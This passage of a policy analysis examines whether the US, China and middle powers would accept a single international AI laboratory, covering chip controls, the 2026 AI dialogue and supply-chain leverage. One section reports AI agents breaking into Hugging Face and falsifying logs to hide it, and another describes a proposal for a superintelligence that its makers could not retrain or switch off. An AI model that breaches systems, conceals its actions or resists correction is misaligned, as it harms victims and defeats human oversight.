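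Washington has thus been willing to sell China its second-best chips, but not its best ones. A single international laboratory would require the United States to give up the frontier programme that the best chips make possible.

Washington also accepted a commercial loss in June 2026, when it ordered foreign users cut off from Mythos 5, but it lifted the order within three weeks. This suggests that the administration can put security ahead of sales at short notice but doesn't want to lose foreign customers for long.

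In July 2025 Trump also ordered officials to create a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The programme would earn money for American companies, and the action plan warns that countries which can't get American AI will turn to rivals. Both are reasons to export, so we can't infer much from the programme about which matters more. But it does show what the United States would expect to lose by joining a sole laboratory, which would take over the most valuable part of the package.

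### American objections to an international authority

Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September 2026 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, in the week of his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

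His officials object to international control as well as to slowing down. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and that the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

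Trump repeated the objection in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In the same speech, he praised the prosperity AI was creating.

A large enough dividend could answer his objection about lost prosperity, but not an objection to the authority itself, and a single laboratory would need far more authority than anything the G20 has considered. The same difficulty arose over the seabed, where the United States won better terms on money and control but still stayed out of the treaty.

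The objection applies less clearly to a deal between two governments. Kratsios said in the same message that the United States was committed to diplomacy and dialogue on AI. An administration that rejects world governance might still accept limits that it negotiates with China, enforces itself and can abandon.

### China's offers to other countries

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at an AI conference in Shanghai, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as a possible international public good and calls for help with digital infrastructure in developing countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

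This language resembles the case for a shared laboratory, but Li was proposing an organisation to coordinate rules and cooperation. Members could keep their frontier programmes, and the organisation would not become the only developer of advanced AI.

In July 2026, again in Shanghai, Xi offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, The Daily Jagran reports.

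Poorer countries could benefit from these offers. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A ministry in Kenya that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides, provided it has the computers to run it. Europeans had no such protection when Washington cut off their access to Mythos 5. A shared cloud platform would not provide it either.

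China also gains influence by helping poorer countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States had asked for talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after these partnerships. They treated help for poorer countries as a success in the competition with Washington. The help may still be sincere, since a government can offer the same loan or model both to reduce inequality and to win allies.

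China's own willingness to accept a share is much harder to judge. China is the giver in all these schemes, and it may dislike depending on a body it does not control. Open-weight releases suggest that Beijing can tolerate losing some income from AI models, since users can run a published model without paying its developer. But the developers have commercial reasons to publish. A company that is behind can win users from a more expensive rival and later sell them computing power or support.

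Publishing open weights would also be hard to reconcile with a single laboratory, because no treaty could control who used the most advanced models once their weights were public. China would have to stop releasing frontier models as well as training them, and would lose one of its best ways to attract developing countries.

China seems less opposed than the United States to international institutions for AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But China has many partners in the UN and a veto in the Security Council, so its support for a UN process doesn't mean it would accept a laboratory in which American allies held most of the votes.

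### China's preference for its own chips

Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI and master advanced chips. China's response to the H200 chip is better evidence of its commitment to this goal than the speech. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the chip because it was trying to develop its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

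Beijing's decision to turn down the best chips on offer makes more sense if it expects Washington to cut off the supply at some point than if it mainly wants to earn as much as possible from AI in the next few years. A share in the laboratory's benefits would carry the same risk, because China would again be relying on others for something it had stopped producing.

Chinese companies may have ordered so few H200s partly because renting was easier. Until the rule of 16 November, they could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, possibly better ones than the H200. If orders stay low now that Washington has restricted remote access, the case that they reflect a deliberate policy of self-reliance will be stronger.

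According to Asia Times, commentators in China agree that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would strengthen this policy. As the critic of *A Narrow Path* argued, a China with its own chips would lose less by leaving a treaty. Each new restriction could therefore eventually raise the dividend needed to keep China in one.

### How Chinese scholars describe the bargain

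Scholars in China often discuss AI talks as part of the trade relationship. A commentary from Fudan University observed that an earlier round of talks had been conducted as diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject. The trade teams were a practical choice because they already met often. The commentary predicted that the new talks would deal pragmatically with export controls and the governance of AI models.

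After the Shenzhen summit, He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called economic ties the anchor of the US-China relationship and said that Washington needed to deal with the negative factors it had introduced. His comments, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), were about the chip rule of 16 November, which China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, put more weight on carrying out what the two presidents had already agreed.

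These accounts suggest that China would like fewer American restrictions in return for cooperation on AI. Fewer restrictions would give Chinese companies more chips and so strengthen the national programme. A sole laboratory would offer nearly the opposite bargain, in which China receives income for closing that programme. However, Global Times is a state newspaper, and scholars who write for it have little freedom to suggest that China give up its national programme.

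### The agreement on "super intelligence"

Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart such talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. That is the closest either government has come to talking about joint development, but the statement is very general, and later agreements did not include a shared project.

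Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, took charge of the new AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they held its first session during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September. At the Washington summit that followed, both governments announced a regular dialogue, another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

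The White House calls this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The name doesn't mean the two presidents agreed on a policy for AI far beyond human ability. Mint reports that the Chinese government kept "artificial intelligence" in its own account and said it respected the American wording.

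According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Chinese version is almost the same. Exchanging views on benefits does not mean sharing them, and the AI terms that the governments announced in September include neither joint development of AI nor division of its proceeds.

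The incident channel is also not close to being useful yet. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether a stolen model or a sudden market crash would count. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree how bad an incident must be before one country tells the other.

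In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to set up the alert channel, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The AI plans he described again included no joint laboratory or shared income.

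In the same speech he described a purely economic bargain. Under a new Board of Trade, the two sides had agreed to seek better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. The deal covers only non-sensitive goods, mostly farm products and consumer goods. Both governments will evidently make deals for economic gain where they think security is not at stake, and they have kept advanced AI out of this one. But Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, so they could link the two later if their leaders wanted to.

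### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards named an agreement on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. He told CNBC that, under the agreement, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and no AI system should start a major military operation by itself.

The agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version seems to cover all major military action, but neither country has to stop developing military AI or let the other inspect it. Xi's remarks, as Global Times reports them, were more general than Bessent's account. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control.

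Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, includes the same exchange.

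The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The reports from Shenzhen mention no working incident channel, no limit on training frontier AI models and no joint project. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

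Few specialists had expected more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. VOA, which reported his remarks, added that Trump had made clear he did not want to share America's technological lead with China.

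### Fear after the summer incidents

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Some people think fear is the most likely route to an agreement, and it would be hard to find a clearer warning than systems from a leading American company acting without permission in the real world. But the two presidents had agreed two months before the attack to hold a dialogue, so the incidents did not start it, though they probably influenced its contents. In September the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent said that future talks could cover agents beyond anyone's control,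 as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

Part of this fear is about the other government more than the technology. If agents like those at Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned of this danger in November and called a hotline "a step in the right direction". A hotline would reduce the risk of such a mistake but leave both countries free to build more capable agents.

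Some companies wanted to do more. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for industry coordination on the speed of AI progress and for global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The government chose not to impose a slowdown, even though the companies that would lose most from one had said they might accept it.

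Amodei and Altman may have had mixed motives, since a common limit would protect a leading company from rivals that might overtake it while it was being careful. But their statements weaken the argument that Washington refuses to slow down only because its companies won't allow it.

Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. If he believes this, he puts the risk of catastrophe far below the level that would greatly change a leading power's choice. In the worked example, the United States wanted more than half of the dividend even at a 5 per cent risk.

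Fear can also be a reason to race, and it helps a treaty only when leaders fear AI itself more than they fear the other side having more of it. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who thinks this way could read the same report on a hacking incident that Amodei read and conclude that the United States should develop AI faster.

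Fear has produced more cooperation on AI between the two governments than the prospect of shared income has. They have agreed to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans involved in major military action, but these promises require much less of them than closing a frontier programme would. Nobody has tested how they would respond to a serious offer of money.

### Public statements as bargaining positions

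Trump's refusal to slow down could be sincere, or it could be partly a way to make other countries offer more, just as a homeowner who hopes for a high price may say the house is not for sale. Governments keep private the smallest share they would accept, because admitting that they would accept a small one would weaken their bargaining position.

Chinese leaders have reason to make generous promises about sharing AI whether or not they mean them. While the United States is ahead, such promises commit China to little, and they make the United States look selfish to countries whose support China wants. Stalin's public support for strict atomic control in 1946 served a similar purpose.

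Trump's statements varied with his audience. On the day he told APEC he would not allow anyone to control or stifle AI, he told NBC that minimum guardrails were a good idea. Mint cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may distinguish rules agreed with China from rules that an international body imposes, but the quotations alone don't show what he would agree to.

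Actions are harder to fake than statements, but governments also use them to bargain. China is giving up computing power it could use now by not buying the H200 chip, and this makes its wish for independence more believable. It may also be hoping that Washington will offer a better chip.

The American position also depends on which officials prevail. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed International, a company with ties to a businesswoman under investigation for possible chip smuggling. His department then helped write the November chip rule, although he also leads the dialogue with Beijing. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, he said all its members were committed to following Trump's instructions. A treaty that closed national programmes for decades would have to survive later presidents, whose instructions might differ.

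## What the consent of weaker states is worth

A share in the laboratory's benefits that failed to persuade the United States or China might still persuade most other governments. The laboratory could then have more than a hundred members, but the two strongest AI programmes would continue outside it. The effect would depend on whether the members could withhold something the United States and China needed, and whether they used that power to restrain both countries or traded it to one of them.

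### What different states can withhold

The states in the chip supply chain have the most obvious power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. German firms supply optics for these machines, Japanese firms make wafers, other materials and production equipment, and South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. A shortage at any of these steps can delay the finished chip, so one country could disrupt production on its own.

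Taiwan has the strongest bargaining position, because its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is also the least free to use that position. It relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States, and it has even less reason to supply China. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would probably refuse to join a treaty that did.

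Wealthy states outside the chip industry can offer money, land and electricity. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), it is plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates, where data centres need less energy. But a developer that loses a site in Canada can look for one in Sweden, so these states have less leverage than a sole supplier such as ASML.

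Poorer states matter mainly because their consent makes a treaty more legitimate and leaves companies fewer places to escape it. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage, but a company that the treaty had shut down could try to rebuild in a country that hadn't signed. If the laboratory distributed $500 billion a year, Forethought's formula would give each country an equal payment of about $130 million, plus an amount based on population. A company planning a $50 billion data centre could easily offer a small country more. The dividend might make governments more willing to cooperate, but stopping companies from rebuilding elsewhere would depend mostly on controls on chips.

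India is an exception among poorer countries because of its size. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest that it could use this position to demand better terms, including the means to build advanced systems at home.

### Withholding chips

Forethought lists several threats other countries could make to push the United States into an international project. The most direct is to stop supplying chips or the equipment for making them.

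An embargo on finished chips could hurt a country's AI developers within months, because they constantly add computing power. If the country's stock of AI chips would otherwise triple every year, a complete embargo lasting one year would leave it with a third of the chips it would have had. An embargo on chipmaking machines would work more slowly, since factories could keep running the machines they already had. Neither would remove chips from existing data centres, so an embargo that began during an intelligence explosion could come too late.

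The suppliers would lose some of their best customers and risk retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that the United States would react even to a cautious joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea to become less dependent. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage participation, or restrict trade in semiconductors under Section 232, a national security provision. American export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington could interfere with the suppliers' sales to other countries.

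Brookings therefore advises against using supply positions to apply pressure. It hopes that both sides will show restraint because each depends on the other. Such restraint may protect a middle power from being cut off, but it won't make the United States close its frontier programme.

Forethought's list also includes supplying China instead of the United States. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers this option essential, because middle powers have little to bargain with if the United States refuses to share its AI and they have nowhere else to go. Davidson admits that threatening to supply China is far outside what is politically acceptable today.

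Switching supply would also change the share of the dividend each leader needed to join a treaty. In the earlier example of a neutral laboratory with a security stake of 100 and no danger, suppose the switch cut the American chance of winning from 65 per cent to 55. The United States would then accept 42.5 per cent of the dividend instead of 67.5, but China, which would otherwise have joined for nothing, would want 17.5 per cent. Withholding supplies from both would make racing more expensive for each without strengthening China, but it would also give both a reason to retaliate.

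### Markets, talent and a rival programme

Closing a market to American AI could take effect quickly, especially in government contracts. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. But European companies would lose tools that their competitors could still use, and the United States could respond with tariffs.

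The strength of this threat depends on what the leader wants. Leicht distinguishes a government that treats AI as a weapon from one that treats it as an export like oil. The exporter needs customers and might make concessions to keep them. A government racing for military advantage would care much less about losing customers, and might already plan to withhold its best models from foreigners.

A ban on citizens working for American AI projects would require little government spending but would hurt researchers. Democracies would find it hard to enforce, and the United States could offer the best people citizenship and higher pay. Britain could not keep much of its AI talent even without such a contest. Chatham House traces a steady movement of researchers to the United States after Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014. Paying researchers well to work at the international laboratory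 would probably achieve more than forbidding them to work elsewhere.

Middle powers could also threaten to build frontier AI together. According to Brookings, a credible joint effort in industrial AI alone would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding sources can provide tens of billions. Five American companies are expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026. The EU's first AI "gigafactories", large publicly supported computing centres, are not due to operate until about mid-2028. Washington would have plenty of time to respond, and could refuse to sell processors to the programme.

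Forethought suggests a cheaper version, in which middle powers buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in an international project. This would give them something valuable to contribute without having to train a competitive model. Forethought also suggests they could threaten to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China, though those threats would also endanger the countries making them.

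The most extreme threats on the list are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. These could work quickly if they worked at all, but most of the countries concerned rely on the United States for their defence. Forethought concedes that many of the threats it lists are far from likely today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed another country was close to AGI and could soon make them powerless.

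Once weaker states become willing to act, they may not have long before acting stops working. Davidson warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so they should make demands early. To preserve some of that leverage, Davidson suggests that the United States let allies install kill switches in its data centres in return for chips. The allies could use the switches if the United States later cut off their access to AI. An American government that still needed the chips might agree, but it would be giving foreign governments the power to destroy some of its most valuable property.

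Forethought argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because under Forethought's plan the United States would concede little and keep control of most decisions. By the same reasoning, threats that might win allies a vote in an American-led project would be too weak to make the United States give up its programme for a neutral one.

### When a leader buys their consent

A leading power can also reward weaker states for helping it win. Forethought's plan would do this through its chip supply commitments. Chip companies would not necessarily lose money, because the laboratory would buy many more chips.

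This could make a treaty with China harder to reach. If money spent on winning over suppliers secured allied support that raised the American chance of winning in the same example from 65 to 70 per cent, the American reservation share would rise from 67.5 to 80 per cent. With the weaker states' 30 per cent, the total would be 110 per cent, so no neutral laboratory could satisfy everyone.

There is still an argument for helping one leader. Forethought hopes a larger lead would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments, and even a few months could be valuable. A larger lead also makes a race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the leader has to use the time for safety, and a government that opposes slowing down might use it to get further ahead.

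Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure the supplies needed for AI, is the closest example of a leader organising suppliers around itself. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, although France initially opposed taking part.

On 15 November the United States signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. The text commits participants to protecting sensitive technology from theft, illicit transfer and "acquisition by hostile actors" (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding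 sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Partners are to receive more secure supply chains and working groups on matters such as AI adoption. Neither report mentions giving partners a dividend from American AI or a vote over it.

China is competing for the same consent. Its World AI Cooperation Organisation began work in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, described by Brookings, which said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The wording is broad enough to cover a joint programme among middle powers, even one without any connection to China.

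Competition between the United States and China means that an international laboratory would have to offer weaker states more for their consent. A country with offers from both Washington and Beijing will compare its share of the laboratory's benefits with the better of those two offers, rather than with nothing. Exclusivity rules would reduce what the laboratory has to offer by forcing the country to choose.

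### Ways to gain from AI without a dividend

Chatham House recommends four approaches for middle powers: specialise, align with a leader, share sovereignty, or hedge. Each could give a country some of what it would want from the laboratory, and so change what it would ask for in return for joining.

A country that specialises until it is indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have, can ask for more in return for its consent. But it is hard to predict which part will matter in ten years, and to keep hold of it. Chatham House calls the sale of DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain, and recommends that governments be able to block such purchases. It also suggests that countries exchange specialised supplies for guaranteed long-term access to the best models.

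Aligning means committing to one leader's technology in return for access and protection. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy resources to negotiate a place in Stargate, the American data-centre project, and is to host a 5-gigawatt AI campus. It gave up the goal of full technological independence. An aligned country would probably join a laboratory for a small dividend if its patron joined. If its patron refused, a small dividend would not be enough, because the laboratory would have to replace American chips, models and perhaps military protection.

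Sharing sovereignty means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other middle powers. A group can demand more than its members could separately, and a leading power can't isolate one member as easily. The EU is the most developed example, though Chatham House doesn't expect it to lead at the AI frontier. EU members still compete over which country will host the computers and whose companies will benefit, so a leading power might have to offer less to win over two or three of them than to satisfy the whole group.

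Hedging means using several suppliers while building independent systems where they matter most. Japan combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for government use. Free open-weight models make hedging easier, and a country that can fall back on them has less to fear from exclusion. A sole laboratory would replace competing frontier developers with one supplier, so such a country would lose some of its freedom to hedge and might ask for a larger dividend or a guaranteed right to keep copies of models.

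The value of exclusion also depends on how far ahead the best models are. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call this gap the "frontier premium". If it is small, a country can do without the laboratory, and persuading it to join depends more on the dividend. If progress is fast and the gap is large, access may be worth more than any likely dividend. They think leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens middle powers.

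Some countries could offer trusted verification instead of chips. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align selectively and mediate between rival systems of rules. Since the United States and China can't easily verify each other's AI, a technically capable third country could certify systems or run inspections. That role would make its consent valuable to both powers without threatening either. It would be much harder for a country that had joined an exclusive American bloc to play this role.

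### The gains that spread through trade

Middle powers might receive most of their benefits from AI by buying and using it. Davidson argues, in work published by Forethought, that AI companies may capture only a small part of the gains, especially if they compete on price, because AI needs other things to create value, such as factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands. Davidson also argues that most of those things are outside the United States. If both claims hold, a large part of AI's economic surplus will go to people and companies in other countries.

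Suppose AI creates gains of 100 and AI companies keep 20. A country with 3 per cent of the factories, expertise and other resources that AI needs might receive 3 per cent of the remaining 80, or 2.4. A dividend of 1 per cent of the AI companies' 20 would bring it only 0.2. Such a country should care much more about access to AI than about its dividend.

A sole laboratory could reduce these gains, because it would have no competitors to keep its prices down. If it kept 50 instead of 20, the country's gain from trade would fall from 2.4 to 1.5, and the country would need 1.8 per cent of the laboratory's income just to make up the difference. A country that expects to gain through trade would therefore want a larger share of that income in return for its consent, unless the treaty limits what the laboratory may charge.

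The argument depends on continued access and on the other resources staying valuable. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw access within days. Other countries would contribute less to production if robots and AI systems replaced their workers and experts, or if the United States built enough factories of its own. Davidson thinks access might keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely but, in case it doesn't, also wants a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. To make this protection binding, the United States would have to give up the power to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which Davidson recognises could seem insane to Americans.

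Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think middle powers can do well by adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wide adoption would increase these countries' gains from trade and make it more expensive for American companies to cut them off. It would also make these countries more dependent, which could force them to accept worse terms later.

Poorer countries would gain less in this way. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one advanced model cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Those prices date from early 2025 and were falling fast. Dennis and colleagues also note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 model. If good models keep spreading this cheaply, a dividend would give poorer countries more money, but they might not need it to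 get access.

### Whether paid consent is free consent

Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could use benefits to coerce weaker ones. A leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions if a weaker state signs an agreement. Or it could provide AI generously until another country's public services depended on it, then threaten to withdraw it. Even rules sincerely meant for safety can limit a country's independence, for example if monitors built into shared computers control what its researchers can do on those computers.

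Wiaterek and Snoeij go further and suggest that "sharing" may resemble dependency. They compare it with global health, where poorer countries have let researchers use their genetic resources but have usually not received the promised benefits, such as pandemic products. They want poorer countries to find bargaining power of their own.

Whether a country benefits from accepting some share depends on what would happen if it refused. Suppose it would gain 5 from AI through ordinary trade. If the laboratory offers it another 2 for signing and would leave its trade alone either way, the country gains by signing. But if the laboratory's members would cut off its trade for refusing, and offer it a total of 2 for signing, the country does better to sign but ends up 3 worse off than if no one had made the offer.

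MAGIC's export controls and Forethought's exclusion of countries from AI-related trade both penalise refusal in this way. Supporters can answer that the restrictions prevent a catastrophe that would also hurt the countries that refuse. That defence is fair if the ban binds everyone, but much less convincing if only weaker states have joined, because they would be giving up advanced AI while the two countries most likely to cause the catastrophe kept developing it.

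Dennis and colleagues don't think these dangers rule out sharing. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and narrow tools for health or farming, and giving poorer countries a real part in designing larger schemes. Payments that no member could cancel and tools that recipients could run on their own computers would reduce opportunities for coercion, but they would also leave the laboratory with less power to punish a country that broke the treaty.

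### What middle powers did in 2025 and 2026

Middle powers have started several joint projects, but none comes close to a rival frontier programme. Canada and Germany agreed to create a Sovereign Technology Alliance and expand secure computing capacity, as ICT Business' *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation* reports. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Fortune (2026).

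Project Tapestry, an open consortium, is trying to train models across borders without moving any country's data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) announces two trial runs, one shared between India's BharatGen and Monash University in Australia. According to the organisers, the trials show that institutions can cooperate in this way, but this is not evidence that they could afford a frontier model.

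The larger efforts remain mostly national and depend on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans to develop AI for robots and industry using about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. When it invited bids in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors.

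Governments have found it easier to cooperate on safety. Britain said in April 2026 that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October it renewed a partnership with Canada that covers security standards, information-sharing and joint technical work.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders support the call, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Kenya. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were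 not among them. The call is not binding, and its reported demands carry no threat to withhold chips or close markets.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the call in September and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. They have asked for international control of frontier AI while helping to secure the leading country's supply chain. So far, they have not made their help conditional on that control.
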